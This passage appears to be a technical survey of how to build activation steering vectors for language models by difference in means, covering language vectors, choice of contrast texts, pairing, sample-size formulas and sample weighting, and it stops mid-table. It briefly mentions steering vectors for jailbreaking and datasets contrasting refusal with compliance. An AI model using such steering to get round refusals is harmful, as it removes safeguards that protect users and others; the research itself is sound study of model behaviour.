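1. Take three random sentences from Wikipedia and translate each into French.
2. Mark the boundaries between matching phrases in the two versions.
3. At each boundary, make a positive text that is English up to that point and French afterwards. Include one version that is French from the start.
4. Pair every positive text with the original English sentence as its negative.
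5. Add the activations of the positives and subtract those of the negatives, each at strength 1.

One of the positives is a sentence about an album that switches from English to French at "critics commending the production de nombreuses chansons". Its negative is the same sentence entirely in English. The tokens before the switch are identical in both texts, and because the model processes text from left to right, their activations are identical too and cancel exactly. After the switch, the meaning still roughly matches, and most of the difference is in the language.

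The three sentences produced 56 additions. The recipe sums them instead of averaging, so one of the original researchers described the result as a vector with strength 56. (If the 56 counts positives and negatives separately, there were 28 pairs and the comparable figure is 28.) The commenter later varied the strength of each addition:

| Strength of each addition | Effect on the text |
|---|---|
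| 0.001 to 0.01 | Very little |
| 0.02 to 0.1 | Drifts in and out of French; names look French |
| 0.2 to 5 | Switches from English to French-looking text |
| 10 | Repeats short words such as "le" and "en" |

One of the original researchers tried the same additions in GPT-2 XL. At layer 6, the additions garbled the text and scattered a few French words through it. At layer 16, the model tended to mention French and wrote a little of it, and at layer 20 it switched to French fairly quickly. A strength of about 0.8 per addition still worked, but 0.5 did not. The researcher estimated that at this scale the additions made up more than 90% of the activations they were applied to, and worried that they were overwriting the prompt's content.

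The vector could move a model towards French but could not supply grammar that the model had never learned, so neither model wrote good French. A typical continuation from GPT-2 small began "Il n'a pas de un hite en tienet parlent". When the commenter gave the unsteered model a French prompt, it did little better, producing a mixture of broken French and Spanish. GPT-2 XL could not write coherent French either, though the commenter found that GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, managed some.

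### French, switching to French, or switching language?

The vector built from the commenter's samples could represent more than one concept. Every positive text contains French and every negative is wholly English, so the vector should contain French. But all but three of the positives, one for each Wikipedia sentence, also change language partway through. By the rule that averaging keeps a feature in proportion to how often it occurs, a "switch to French" feature and a general "change language" feature would each keep about nine-tenths of their strength or more.

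Another commenter preferred this vector to the single-pair ones because its samples seemed to clearly represent a switch from English to French, but acknowledged that it might represent switching between languages in general. The model drifts in and out of French at low strengths, which suggests the vector represents switching, but repeats "le" and "en" at high strength, which suggests French itself.

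A French prompt would help to tell the three readings apart. A vector for French should keep the model writing in French, a vector for changing language should make it switch to another language, and a vector for switching to French might do very little, since the prompt is already in French. The commenter's published samples all start from English prompts, where the three readings predict much the same behaviour.

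Choosing samples that fit only one reading is easier. To capture French alone, each pair would be a French sentence and its English translation, with no language switch in either. To capture switching in general, the positive samples would switch between languages in many combinations (English to French, French to English, German to Spanish), and the negative samples would be single-language texts in all of those languages.

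### How parallel sentences cancel meaning

Recent work on language vectors mostly uses texts in a single language, and some of it uses the same texts translated into many languages. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) averages the activations over all tokens and texts in each language. Because the texts are translations of one another, it assumes that the averages share their content and differ mainly in language. It then subtracts the average over all the languages:

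rₗ = vₗ − v̄

Here vₗ is the average activation for language l, v̄ is the mean of those averages, and rₗ is the resulting language vector. Subtracting v̄ removes topics that all the translations share, such as floods or elections. Without translations, topics cancel only if every language's texts cover them in the same proportions.

The vector's meaning depends on what researchers subtract. French minus English points towards French and away from English. French minus the average of all languages points towards whatever distinguishes French from the others, and gives English no special role. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) and *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) instead subtract the average of only the *other* languages from the target language. If every language has equal weight, the result has the same direction as rₗ but is longer by a factor of L/(L − 1), where L is the number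 of languages. Rescaling the vector to length 1 removes this factor.

### What 32 languages showed

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) provides the broadest comparison of these methods. It has 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages, and native speakers corrected the translations. For each target language, a model receives all 2,240 questions, most of them written in other languages, and steering must make it answer in the target language. A language detector checks the language of each answer, and a second model, Qwen3-8B, grades its relevance. The score is the harmonic mean of the two results, on a scale from 0 to 100.

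The difference in means did best in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference in means | 84.5 |
| Changing language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Weights of a linear classifier | 48.6 |
| Difference in means in a sparse autoencoder | 42.3 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 |
| PCA | 15.1 |

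Each vector was the average activation over 10 million tokens of web text in the target language, minus the same average for the source language. The score for French was 96.4, although the original researchers had failed with French in 2023. PCA again lost the mean, because it centred each language's activations before computing directions.

Steering also beat plain instructions, the reverse of the result in AxBench. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because its scores come from the best settings found, while the instructions were single fixed sentences such as "Respond in German". The instructions also scored only 7.1 when the target was English, which suggests a problem with that part of the baseline. That low score does not account for the gap, because with English left out, steering still scores about 84 and the English instruction about 70.

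The averages hide large differences between languages. The difference in means scored above 90 for 19 of the 32 languages, but only 8.5 for Tibetan, 15.6 for Maltese and 32.9 for Georgian. A plain English instruction scored 68.7 for Maltese and 80.3 for Georgian, so the model could produce relevant answers in both languages when told to. Llama may be weak in these languages, but that cannot fully explain the vector's low scores.

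Sparse autoencoders may have scored low because of how CLaS-Bench used them. *LangFIR* (2026) finds autoencoder features that are consistently active on text in the target language, then discards those that are also active on random sequences of tokens. Vectors built from the remaining features beat strong residual-stream methods across three models and twelve languages, without needing translations. This suggests that an ordinary average includes features that have little to do with language.

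Language seems fairly separate from other things people want to steer. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that language vectors were nearly perpendicular to vectors for conciseness and for jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse), so a French vector need not also make the answers shorter. Adding all three kinds of vector at once steered more successfully than prompting in every model tested.

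### What still leaks in

A vector built from translated texts can still contain more than language. Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, used language vectors to improve accuracy when a model sees worked examples in English and then a question in another language. They ran the model on matching English and target-language sets of six questions with answers, averaged the activations over all tokens, and took the mean difference between the two languages. Across twelve languages, the vectors raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, from 61.0% to 65.9%. Vectors built from only the last token of each text lowered it to 59.9%. Averaging over tokens presumably helps because the whole text is in the same language, while the last token also reflects how that text ended.

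Only some of the gains are due to language. The layer, strength and position were tuned separately for each language, and random vectors tuned in the same way also helped. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, Llama scored 61.4% without steering, 63.4% with random vectors and 64.3% with language vectors, so the gain from random vectors was about two-thirds as large as the gain from language vectors.

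Kirtane and Huang tested whether the vectors carried content from their source texts by computing them on one task and applying them to another in Qwen2.5-7B. Five of the six combinations at least matched the unsteered model on average. In the sixth, vectors from MSVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, cut accuracy on XNLI from 75.2% to 48.0%. Accuracy in Thai fell to 29.0%, below the one-third expected from random guessing.

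The paper suggests that the MSVAMP vectors captured mathematical patterns that interfere with the other task. This cannot be the full explanation, because vectors from MGSM, which is also mathematical, did not harm XNLI. Still, the subtraction clearly left something other than language in the vectors. Results for vectors from general parallel sentences also support this. In Llama, they raised MGSM accuracy by only one point, compared with nearly five for vectors from MGSM itself, and they lowered accuracy on XNLI. The better vectors probably helped partly because they matched the task.

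The vectors reflect real relationships between languages. The vectors for Catalan and Galician were almost parallel, as were those for Hindi and Urdu, which are closely related but use different scripts. Other groupings, such as Turkish with Basque and Japanese, are harder to explain by ancestry. All of these vectors also subtract English, which accounts for some of their similarity.

Averaging is well suited to language because language has a large effect on activations. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) compared sentences with their translations and with unrelated sentences in the same language, using 1,500 groups of parallel sentences in 18 languages. In 36.2% of comparisons, the unrelated sentence was closer to the original than the translation was. A shift that large is easy to find even in imperfect data. For the same reason, a small imbalance between the languages of the positive and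 negative texts could hide a subtler concept, such as honesty.

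## Choosing the contrast and the samples

A concept subtler than language needs more care in choosing both the contrast and the samples.

### The negative side

The negative texts can be neutral or show the opposite of the concept. A researcher can also subtract the average of general text instead of writing negative texts. Each choice gives a different vector. With the sports stories, subtracting general text left words typical of dramatic fiction, while subtracting other stories left "scoreboard" and "Wembley".

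A toy model shows why subtracting opposite text and subtracting neutral text give different vectors. Suppose activations record only warmth and emotional intensity. Loving texts average (3, 2), hateful texts (−3, 2) and neutral texts (0, 0). Loving minus hateful is (6, 0), because both kinds of text are equally intense and the intensity cancels. Loving minus neutral is (3, 2), which keeps the intensity. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.83, and the first pushes twice as far along warmth at the same steering strength. Subtracting the first vector from a neutral text makes it hateful, while subtracting the second makes it cold and flat.

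An opposite therefore suits a concept with two clear ends, especially if the researcher wants to steer in both directions. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) contrasts happy with sad and old with young. Neutral text is better for adding a concept to ordinary writing. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) had a language model write contrasting sentence endings. They told it to make the negative ending neutral and to use an opposite only if no neutral ending existed.

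Objects like churches and balloons have no opposite. For each of seven such objects, Dixon and colleagues took about 700 sentences that mention it and 700 random sentences about the other six. For churches, the other six are babies, balloons, books, clouds, flowers and footballs. Sentences about these can stand in for neutral text as long as the six objects have little in common that churches lack.

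Using the average of general text as the contrast takes the least work, since the researcher needs only examples of the target. Jorgensen and colleagues used it to change the genre of stories. Without steering, Llama 2 7B continued a story about a boy kicking a football with his plan to turn professional. With the fantasy vector, the boy found a magical fairy in the garden. The drawback is that no negative text matches the format or style of the target examples, so those features can remain in the vector along with the concept.

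Their experiments on toxic comments show how much the target examples matter. The researchers averaged activations over two target sets, non-toxic comments and "loving" text written by GPT-3.5. They subtracted the average for general text from each and used the resulting vectors to steer GPT-2 Small. Both vectors reduced toxicity. The loving vector reduced it more but also made the text more positive, while the non-toxic vector had little effect on positivity. The non-toxic set is therefore the better choice for making a forum civil without making it affectionate.

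The loving vector also beat "Love" minus "Hate" on both toxicity and sentiment. But the loving vector came from a whole dataset and the love–hate vector from a single pair of words, so this result does not show that general text is a better negative than an opposite.

### Matched pairs or two separate sets

The difference in means can be computed from unpaired texts. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) defines it with two separate sets of prompts. Even when the texts come in pairs, re-pairing them doesn't change the vector. In the earlier toy model, the pair differences (4, 1) and (2, −1) averaged to (3, 0). If the two pairs swap their second texts, the differences become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which also average to (3, 0).

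Here, the swap raises directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the pair differences and their mean, from 0.93 to 0.95. As Braun points out, this measure depends on the pairing, unlike the vector.

Pairing helps at an earlier stage, when the researcher chooses which texts to include. For any one of the numbers in an activation, the variance of the steering vector over repeated draws of N pairs is

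Var(v) = [Var(a⁺) + Var(a⁻) − 2 Cov(a⁺, a⁻)] / N

The covariance term is zero when the two sets of N texts are drawn independently, but it is usually positive for matched pairs, because an unusual topic shifts both activations in the same direction. If each side has variance 1 and the correlation within pairs is 0.8, the variance of the mean difference is 0.4/N for matched pairs and 2/N for independent sets. In that case, 20 matched pairs give as precise an estimate as 100 positive and 100 negative texts drawn independently.

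In the decomposition used earlier, the covariance is the variance of tᵢ, the part shared by the two texts of a pair, provided their individual parts are unrelated. Re-pairing the texts afterwards keeps the benefit, because each topic still appears once on each side. But the topics no longer cancel within each difference, so the spread of the differences overstates the vector's uncertainty. A researcher who wants an error estimate should therefore keep a record of the original pairs.

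*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) takes some of its matched pairs from a dataset in which people preferred one answer to a prompt over another. Where a dataset has no ready-made negatives, the paper suggests choosing answers of similar meaning from a pool of candidates. Real material such as toxic comments may have no natural match, in which case the practical choice is to use two unpaired sets.

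*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) instead splits ready-made pairs for hallucination and sycophancy into independent positive and negative pools, and estimates each vector from 128 examples per side. If the researchers drew those examples independently, most of the positive texts would be missing their matching negatives, and the vector would have more topic noise than one estimated from 128 of the original pairs.

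A third design pairs every prompt with every answer. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) combines 100 harmless instructions with 100 ways of refusing and 100 ways of complying, which makes 10,000 texts on each side. Every instruction appears equally often on both sides, so its contribution cancels. But the 10,000 refusal texts contain only 100 wordings of a refusal, so the noise from those wordings is as large as it would be with 100 samples. Adding more instructions doesn't reduce it.

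### What to vary and what to hold fixed

The two texts in a pair should be as alike as possible, while the pairs should differ from one another as much as possible. For the features that most often cause trouble, this works out as follows:

| Feature | Within a pair | Across pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The same | Many topics |
| Wording | The same except where it expresses the concept | No repeated template |
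| Length | The same, or the positive text longer in half the pairs | Short and long |
| Answer letter | Different, if the letter is the answer | Each letter positive in half the pairs |

Some datasets meet only half of these requirements. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* uses minimal text pairs, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects per concept. It creates similar image pairs by having a model generate a picture from a description and then edit it towards each end of the concept. In the text pairs, the subject cancels almost completely. But every pair for a concept contrasts the same two words, so any other difference between "happy" and "sad", such as how common they are, remains in the average. Using "cheerful" and "gloomy" in some pairs would weaken that difference.

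Dixon and colleagues asked the language model for much more variety. It had to write the beginning of a sentence without hinting at the concept, then two short endings, one with the concept and one without. For giraffes, one sentence has a woman look out of the window and see "an elegant tall", followed by either "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". The two endings had to match in length, grammatical role, register and topic. Across the set, the model had to vary the setting, the sentence structure and how openly the concept appears, and it could not use any template or ending more than twice.

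Answer letters need special care because they must differ within each pair. Tan and colleagues assigned them at random, which cancels the letter's effect only on average. With N pairs, the typical imbalance leaves about 1/√N of the difference between "A" and "B" in the vector, or 32% with 10 pairs and 6% with 250. Giving each letter to exactly half of the positive texts removes this remainder without adding pairs.

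"Yes" and "No" answers raise the same problem. If every statement described the behaviour, the matching answer would always be "Yes", and the vector would partly represent agreement. Reversing some of the statements solves this. For example, one dataset that Braun used tests willingness to manipulate people, and one of its statements promises openness about one's motives, so the answer that matches the behaviour is "No".

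Some features can stay the same across all pairs. A researcher who plans to steer chat replies can use only chat replies as samples, because a format shared by both sides of a pair cancels out. The samples then also resemble the text being steered, which can make the vector more effective. For example, language vectors computed from mathematics problems helped more on mathematics than vectors computed from general sentences.

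### The prompt form and the token

The same question can produce different activations depending on how the researcher presents it and where in the text they read the activation. Braun compared seven prompt types on the 36 two-choice datasets. Each type used an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, a prefilled answer (the text already ends in the chosen answer), or some combination of these. A prompt with none of the three would be identical on the positive and negative sides, so only seven of the eight possible combinations provide a contrast.

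The activation came from the answer token for prefilled prompts, and from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, for the others. Each vector again used 250 pairs, and the tests used the same plain questions for all seven types.

The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions:

| Prompt types compared | Cosine similarity between their vectors |
|---|---|
| Prefilled, with an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
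| All prefilled types | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| All types without a prefilled answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| All seven types | 0.07 to 0.86 |

The lowest cosine similarities must come from comparing a prefilled prompt type with one that is not prefilled. Braun and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer and continuing after it require different computations. Sampling noise does not explain the low similarities, because two vectors from the same prompt type have a cosine similarity above 0.99 when each uses 200 to 500 pairs.

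The steering effects were much more alike. Every prompt type moved the model towards the behaviour on average, but away from it on between 29% and 43% of test questions, and none was clearly best. The dataset mattered far more than the prompt type. On the six most steerable datasets, the average effect on the logit difference was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on the prompt type. On the six least steerable, the average effect was negative for some prompt types, and steering moved the model away from the behaviour on about half of the questions. For many pairs of prompt types, the effects were correlated across datasets at above 0.8.

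Braun concludes that the prompt types give different linear approximations of the same nonlinear behaviour, and that better prompts cannot make steering work for a behaviour the model represents poorly. The results rule out a single true vector for each behaviour.

Low cosine similarities between steering vectors do not rule out a common component. Suppose two vectors each have a cosine similarity of 0.26 with a direction that steers the model effectively, and are otherwise unrelated. Their cosine similarity with each other is then 0.26², or about 0.07, the lowest value in the comparison. Both could steer the model through that shared component, while the rest of each vector, which reflects the prompt format, had little effect.

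However, the format-specific parts of the vectors probably do affect the output, in ways that mostly average out over a dataset. If they had no effect, the vectors should help and harm the same individual questions, but often they did not. Correlations between the vectors' effects on individual questions were mixed, and the vector from prompts with only worked examples correlated negatively with many of the others. Braun acknowledges that the plain test questions may also have favoured some prompt types over others.

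Adding an instruction made the pair differences agree much more closely, especially without a prefilled answer, but it did not improve steering. A likely reason is that all the positive prompts in a dataset then contain the same instruction. Averaging does not remove this confound, and the pair differences agree partly because of the shared wording.

The best token depends on where the concept shows. For a choice between two answers, the answer token is a natural pick. Language and tone run through a whole text, so averaging over all tokens makes more sense, and for language vectors it worked better than using the last token. This average dilutes a concept that appears only briefly. If 5 of 50 tokens express it, the average keeps a tenth of its strength. When the choice is unclear, a researcher can compute a candidate vector at each layer and token position and select one, as *High-Dimensional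 Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* describes. The final test then needs fresh examples, because the best of many candidates will look better than it is on the data used to choose it.

### Who writes the samples

Language models now write much of the sample text. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the happy and sad chef examples, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the sentence beginnings and endings for Dixon and colleagues, who checked all 507 items by hand. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write 72 pairs for each of 500 concepts, a total of 36,000 pairs, which is far more than a research team could practically write itself.

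A model can also produce close matches on request, which are rare in text people wrote for other purposes. But a model tends to repeat itself, and if it expresses politeness with the same few phrases each time, the average will keep those phrases. Text by many people varies more, but its labels can be noisy and its topics uneven. None of these studies compares human and model writers with all else equal, so the choice rests on these practical considerations.

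The same person or model should write both the positive and the negative samples. AxBench's positive and negative replies come from different models, so its difference in means can include how the models differ in style. Yang and colleagues avoid this by having one model write both replies to the same instruction.

### How much the particular samples matter

In their test suite, SteerScope, Yang and colleagues measured sample sensitivity, which is how much a vector's effect depends on which samples the researcher draws. For each concept, they drew five training subsets of 24 texts, positive and negative combined, and built a vector from each subset. They steered the model with each vector on 20 prompts, always at the same strength, and scored the answers from 0 to 2, as AxBench does. They computed sample sensitivity as the standard deviation of the five vectors' gains over the unsteered model,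 averaged over 50 concepts.

For Gemma 2 2B, the results included:

| Method | Average gain | Sample sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| Same calculation with shuffled labels | −0.017 | 0.034 |
| A-PSR, a trained vector whose strength adapts to each token | 0.628 | 0.119 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.375 | 0.161 |
| Prompting | 0.785 | 0 |

Prompting has zero sensitivity because it uses no training samples. The difference in means has low sensitivity, but that sensitivity is still larger than its average gain, so for a single concept, an unlucky subset of 24 texts could easily turn a small benefit into a small loss. A-PSR is three times as sensitive as the difference in means, but its gain is about five times its sensitivity.

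In the row with shuffled labels, positive and negative texts are mixed at random, so the vectors contain no concept on average. Their effects still vary almost as much as those of the difference in means. Most of the variation for the difference in means may therefore be the ordinary fluctuation that any small change in the vector causes in the generated text and its grades. That makes it weak evidence that some subsets express the concept much better than others. The test also used few samples and a small model. On Gemma 2 9B, the same number of texts produced an average gain of 0.209 for the difference in means and 0.007 for shuffled labels.

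### Weighting the samples

An ordinary average gives a weak example of toxicity the same weight as a blatant one. Dixon and colleagues instead give more weight to samples that they estimate contribute more to the model's representation of the concept. They make this estimate with influence functions, which approximate how a model would change if it trained a little more on one text.

The sentence endings described above define the concept. For each sentence beginning, the researchers take the log-probability per token of the ending with the concept and subtract that of the neutral ending. They calculate which changes to the model's parameters would most increase this difference, scale each result to length 1, and average over all the sentences to get a direction q. Each sample z then receives the score

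s(z) = −qᵀ (G + δI)⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the model's prediction error on the sample, and a training step on z would move the parameters the opposite way. The matrix G measures how strongly parameter changes would alter the model's predictions on 100 Wikipedia extracts, and δ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. A sample scores highly if training on it would make the concept more likely without disturbing much else. The scores are separate for each layer, and after standardising them the researchers turn them into weights:

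wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

A large τ makes the weights nearly equal, and a small one puts almost all the weight on the top sample.

The researchers tested these weights in two methods, AcT and LinEAS, but not in a plain difference in means. Both methods replace each number a in the activation with αa + β. AcT calculates α and β directly, while LinEAS trains them for all layers together. If α is fixed at 1, the AcT formula reduces to adding a weighted difference in means, so the results are still relevant to the simpler method.

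The table compares equal weights with influence weights at the same nominal strength. A language model judged whether the output mentioned the target object or was toxic. MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, measures how much general ability remained under toxicity steering.

| Model and method | Mentions target object | Toxic output | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, AcT | 71% → 72% | 8.3% → 3.1% | 52% → 44% |
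| Gemma 2 2B, LinEAS | 54% → 58% | 9.5% → 1.8% | 52% → 52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AcT | 25% → 3% | 25.7% → 17.7% | 52% → 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, LinEAS | 29% → 42% | 10.1% → 5.2% | 55% → 55% |

Without steering, 34.4% of Gemma's output and 26.8% of Llama's was toxic. Weighting reduced toxicity in all four comparisons. With LinEAS, it did so without lowering MMLU accuracy, which is the best evidence for weighting. With AcT, the reduction came with heavy damage, and Llama's accuracy fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. Weighting may simply have made AcT steer more strongly. Dixon and colleagues leave a comparison at equal levels of damage to future work.

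TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. With 1,024 pairs, weighting raised the probability assigned to true answers under AcT from 40.0% to 48.2% in Gemma and from 44.7% to 47.4% in Llama. But the share of questions on which the top-ranked answer was correct fell slightly in all four comparisons with 1,024 pairs, though it rose in all four with 32 pairs.

Weighting also makes the average noisier. In the middle layers, where the scores for toxicity were concentrated, 1,000 weighted comments had an effective sample size of 10 to 100, so the weighted average was about as noisy as an unweighted average of 10 to 100 comments. Weighting helps only if the favoured samples express the concept better by enough to outweigh the added noise.

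Projecting samples' activations onto a difference in means computed from the same sentence endings is a way to rank them that takes less compute. This ranking correlated at only 0.32 with the influence ranking, so the two methods favour different samples. The researchers did not steer with weights from the projection ranking, and it might work equally well.

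## How many samples the average needs

The number of pairs the average needs depends on how much the difference within each pair varies from one pair to the next. For most of the behaviours that Braun tested in Llama 2 7B Chat, a few hundred pairs are enough for the vector's direction to stabilise. The vector's effect on a model's output usually levels off earlier, between 20 and 150 pairs. A short calculation accounts for much of this gap, and researchers can repeat it for any new concept.

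### The error of an average

In the decomposition used earlier, each pair difference is dᵢ = c + k + eᵢ. Write d̄ for the true mean, c + k, which the average would reach with unlimited pairs of the same kind. The error of the steering vector v is then the average of the noise terms:

v − d̄ = (1/N) Σ eᵢ

The squared length of this error is a sum of N² products eᵢ · eⱼ, divided by N². If the pairs are independent, the products of two different noise terms average to zero. That leaves the N products of a term with itself. Each of these averages V, the total variance of the pair differences, which is the sum of the variances of all 4,096 numbers. So

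E‖v − d̄‖² = N × V / N² = V/N

Doubling the number of pairs halves the squared error. Halving the length of the error takes four times as many pairs.

For steering, the direction of the vector matters more than its length. In thousands of dimensions, the error is usually almost perpendicular to d̄. The two then form the short sides of a right-angled triangle with v as the long side, which gives

cos(v, d̄) ≈ ‖d̄‖ / √(‖d̄‖² + V/N) = 1/√(1 + ρ/N)

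Here ρ = V/‖d̄‖² is the noise ratio, the total variance of the pair differences divided by the squared length of their true mean. With N = 1, the formula gives the cosine similarity of a typical single pair difference with the true mean, 1/√(1 + ρ). To reach a target cosine similarity C, the researcher needs

N = ρ × C²/(1 − C²)

pairs. For a target of 0.95, that is about 9.3 times ρ.

If the difference from a single pair typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the true mean, then 1 + ρ = 1/0.5² = 4, so ρ is 3 and the average needs about 28 pairs. If the similarity is only 0.2, then 1 + ρ = 25, so ρ is 24 and the average needs about 222 pairs. The table lists other cases.

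| Single-pair cosine | ρ | Pairs for 0.80 | Pairs for 0.90 | Pairs for 0.95 | Pairs for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 28 | 148 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 18 | 43 | 94 | 498 |
| 0.2 | 24 | 43 | 102 | 222 | 1,182 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 176 | 422 | 916 | 4,876 |

The number of pairs needed depends on the concept. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 takes more than five times as many pairs.

If the positive and negative texts are separate groups instead of pairs, each group contributes its own error:

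E‖v − d̄‖² = V₊/N₊ + V₋/N₋

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the 1/N rate for a difference in means between a fixed set of concept examples and a growing set of random ones. The theorem therefore covers only the error from the random examples. If each group's total variance is 10 times the squared length of d̄, then 50 texts on each side give a cosine similarity of 0.85. With 50 positive texts and unlimited negative ones, it rises only to 0.91, because the error from the 50 positive texts remains.

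### What the formula assumes

The main assumption is that the pairs are independent draws from the range of pairs the researcher cares about. Pairs that share a topic, a template or an author are not. Suppose the researcher writes m pairs on each of T topics, and split the total variance into a part B between topics and a part W within them. Then

E‖v − d̄‖² = B/T + W/(T × m)

If ρ = 24 and half of the variance is between topics, then B and W are both 12 in units where ‖d̄‖ = 1. Two hundred pairs on 200 topics give a squared error of 0.12 and a cosine similarity of 0.94. Two hundred pairs on 10 topics give a squared error of 12/10 + 12/200 = 1.26 and a cosine similarity of 0.67. Writing more pairs on the same 10 topics barely helps, because the 12/10 term shrinks only when topics are added, which is why the earlier advice was to vary the pairs.

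The triangle also requires noise that spreads over many directions. If most of the noise lies along a few, such as the difference between the answer letters "A" and "B", the error may by chance point partly along d̄ or against it. The formula then gives a typical value, but individual draws can be well above or below it. A few unusually long pair differences cause a similar problem, because they dominate both the average and the estimate of V. Plotting the lengths is enough to spot them. In Braun's 36 datasets, the lengths had roughly bell-shaped distributions, so long outliers were not a serious problem there.

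### From a pilot to a sample size

A researcher rarely knows ρ in advance but can estimate it from a small pilot:

1. Write 20 to 30 pairs with the same variety of topics and wording that the full set will have, and compute their mean v.
2. Estimate the total variance as S = Σ‖dᵢ − v‖² / (N − 1).
3. Estimate the squared length of the true mean as ‖v‖² − S/N. The subtraction matters because noise makes the average of a few pairs too long.
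4. Divide S by the result of step 3 to get ρ, and multiply by 9.3 for a target of 0.95.
5. Collect that many pairs and check the vector by comparing two halves of the data.

Suppose a pilot of 20 pairs gives S = 120 and ‖v‖² = 11. Noise accounts for 120/20 = 6 of the 11, which leaves 5 for the true mean. So ρ is 120/5 = 24, and the full set needs about 222 pairs. Without the subtraction, the researcher would calculate ρ as 120/11 = 10.9 and stop at about 100 pairs. If the subtraction leaves zero or less, the pilot has not detected a common direction, either because the pilot is too small or because there is no common direction.

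Directional agreement has the same bias in a small sample, because each difference is part of the mean it is compared with. With ρ = 24 and 20 pairs, it is about 0.30 when the true value is 0.20. Pair differences with no common direction would give a value of about 0.22. Comparing the differences with one another avoids this bias. Their average cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + ρ), or 0.04 when ρ is 24.

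For the final check, the researcher splits the pairs at random into two halves, computes a vector from each, and takes the cosine similarity r between them. Each half has N/2 pairs and its own independent noise, so r is about 1/(1 + 2ρ/N). The cosine similarity of the full vector with the true mean is then about

√(2r/(1 + r))

Halves that agree at 0.82 therefore correspond to a full vector at 0.95. Several random splits, averaged, give a steadier value than one.

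The split has to keep related samples in the same half. In the example with 10 topics, a random split puts every topic in both halves, so both contain the same topic noise. The vectors from the two halves would have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, which suggests 0.99 for the full vector, although its true cosine similarity is 0.67. Putting five topics in one half and the other five in the second would expose this error.

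### Braun's convergence test

Braun made the most detailed measurement of how quickly the direction stabilizes as more pairs are averaged. He used layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and the 36 two-choice datasets, with pairs in the standard prefilled format. For each dataset, he computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, in steps of 15, computed a vector from each, and measured its cosine similarity with the reference. He repeated this 25 times for each size.

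Most datasets passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, though the speed varied a good deal, and concepts that steer well settled faster. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable vector in most datasets, and used 250 as the default in the rest of the thesis.

These cosine similarities are higher than the true ones because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. A subset of 100 supplies a fifth of the reference, so part of its noise is in both vectors. For a subset of n pairs drawn from a reference of M, the expected reading is about

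√((1 + ρ/M) / (1 + ρ/n))

If the pair differences had no common direction, this would still give √(100/500), or 0.45, at 100 pairs.

Solving the same expression for ρ gives about 31 when the measured cosine similarity is 0.90 at 100 pairs. The true cosine similarity at 100 pairs is then about 0.87, and reaching 0.95 takes about 290 pairs. If the measured value is 0.95 at 150 pairs, ρ is about 24, the true cosine similarity is 0.93, and reaching 0.95 takes about 225 pairs. Most datasets did better than these two thresholds and need fewer pairs, while the slowest need more. Braun's default of 250 pairs gives a true cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.95 at the thresholds, so it was a sound choice, but 150 is a little optimistic.

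These numbers apply to one prompt format. Braun repeated the test with prompts that begin with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and stop just before the answer. For most datasets, 10 pairs were enough to pass 0.95. That implies a ρ of about 1, compared with 24 to 31 at the thresholds for the standard format. Adding the chosen answer to the end of these prompts slowed convergence again, but every dataset stayed above 0.8 even for small subsets.

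The faster convergence did not improve steering. It probably came from the instructions' shared wording, which lengthens d̄ and lowers ρ. A small ρ means the average settles quickly, but not necessarily on the concept.

### When the behaviour stops improving

Other studies vary the number of pairs and measure the model's behaviour. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, tested Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on questions from the same model-written collection that Braun used. The questions covered personality traits, political bias, and behaviours such as corrigibility and power seeking. They measured the change in the percentage of test questions on which the model chose the answer that matched the behaviour, averaged over all behaviours.

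Vectors built from 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the training questions gave almost identical curves across layers and steering strengths. Since 20% was already 160 samples, the researchers then tried smaller sets, with sizes from the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). They place the point of diminishing returns at around 80 samples in one part of the paper and around 100 in another. The nearest sizes in that sequence are 55, 89 and 144, so the test is too coarse to distinguish the two figures.

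Averaging over behaviours can also hide those that need more samples. The peak effect varied across behaviours with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, and a behaviour with a weak effect could still be improving at 160 samples without visibly changing the average.

Hao and colleagues also measured side effects. They steered at strength 2 and recorded the change in the model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test:

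| Samples | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
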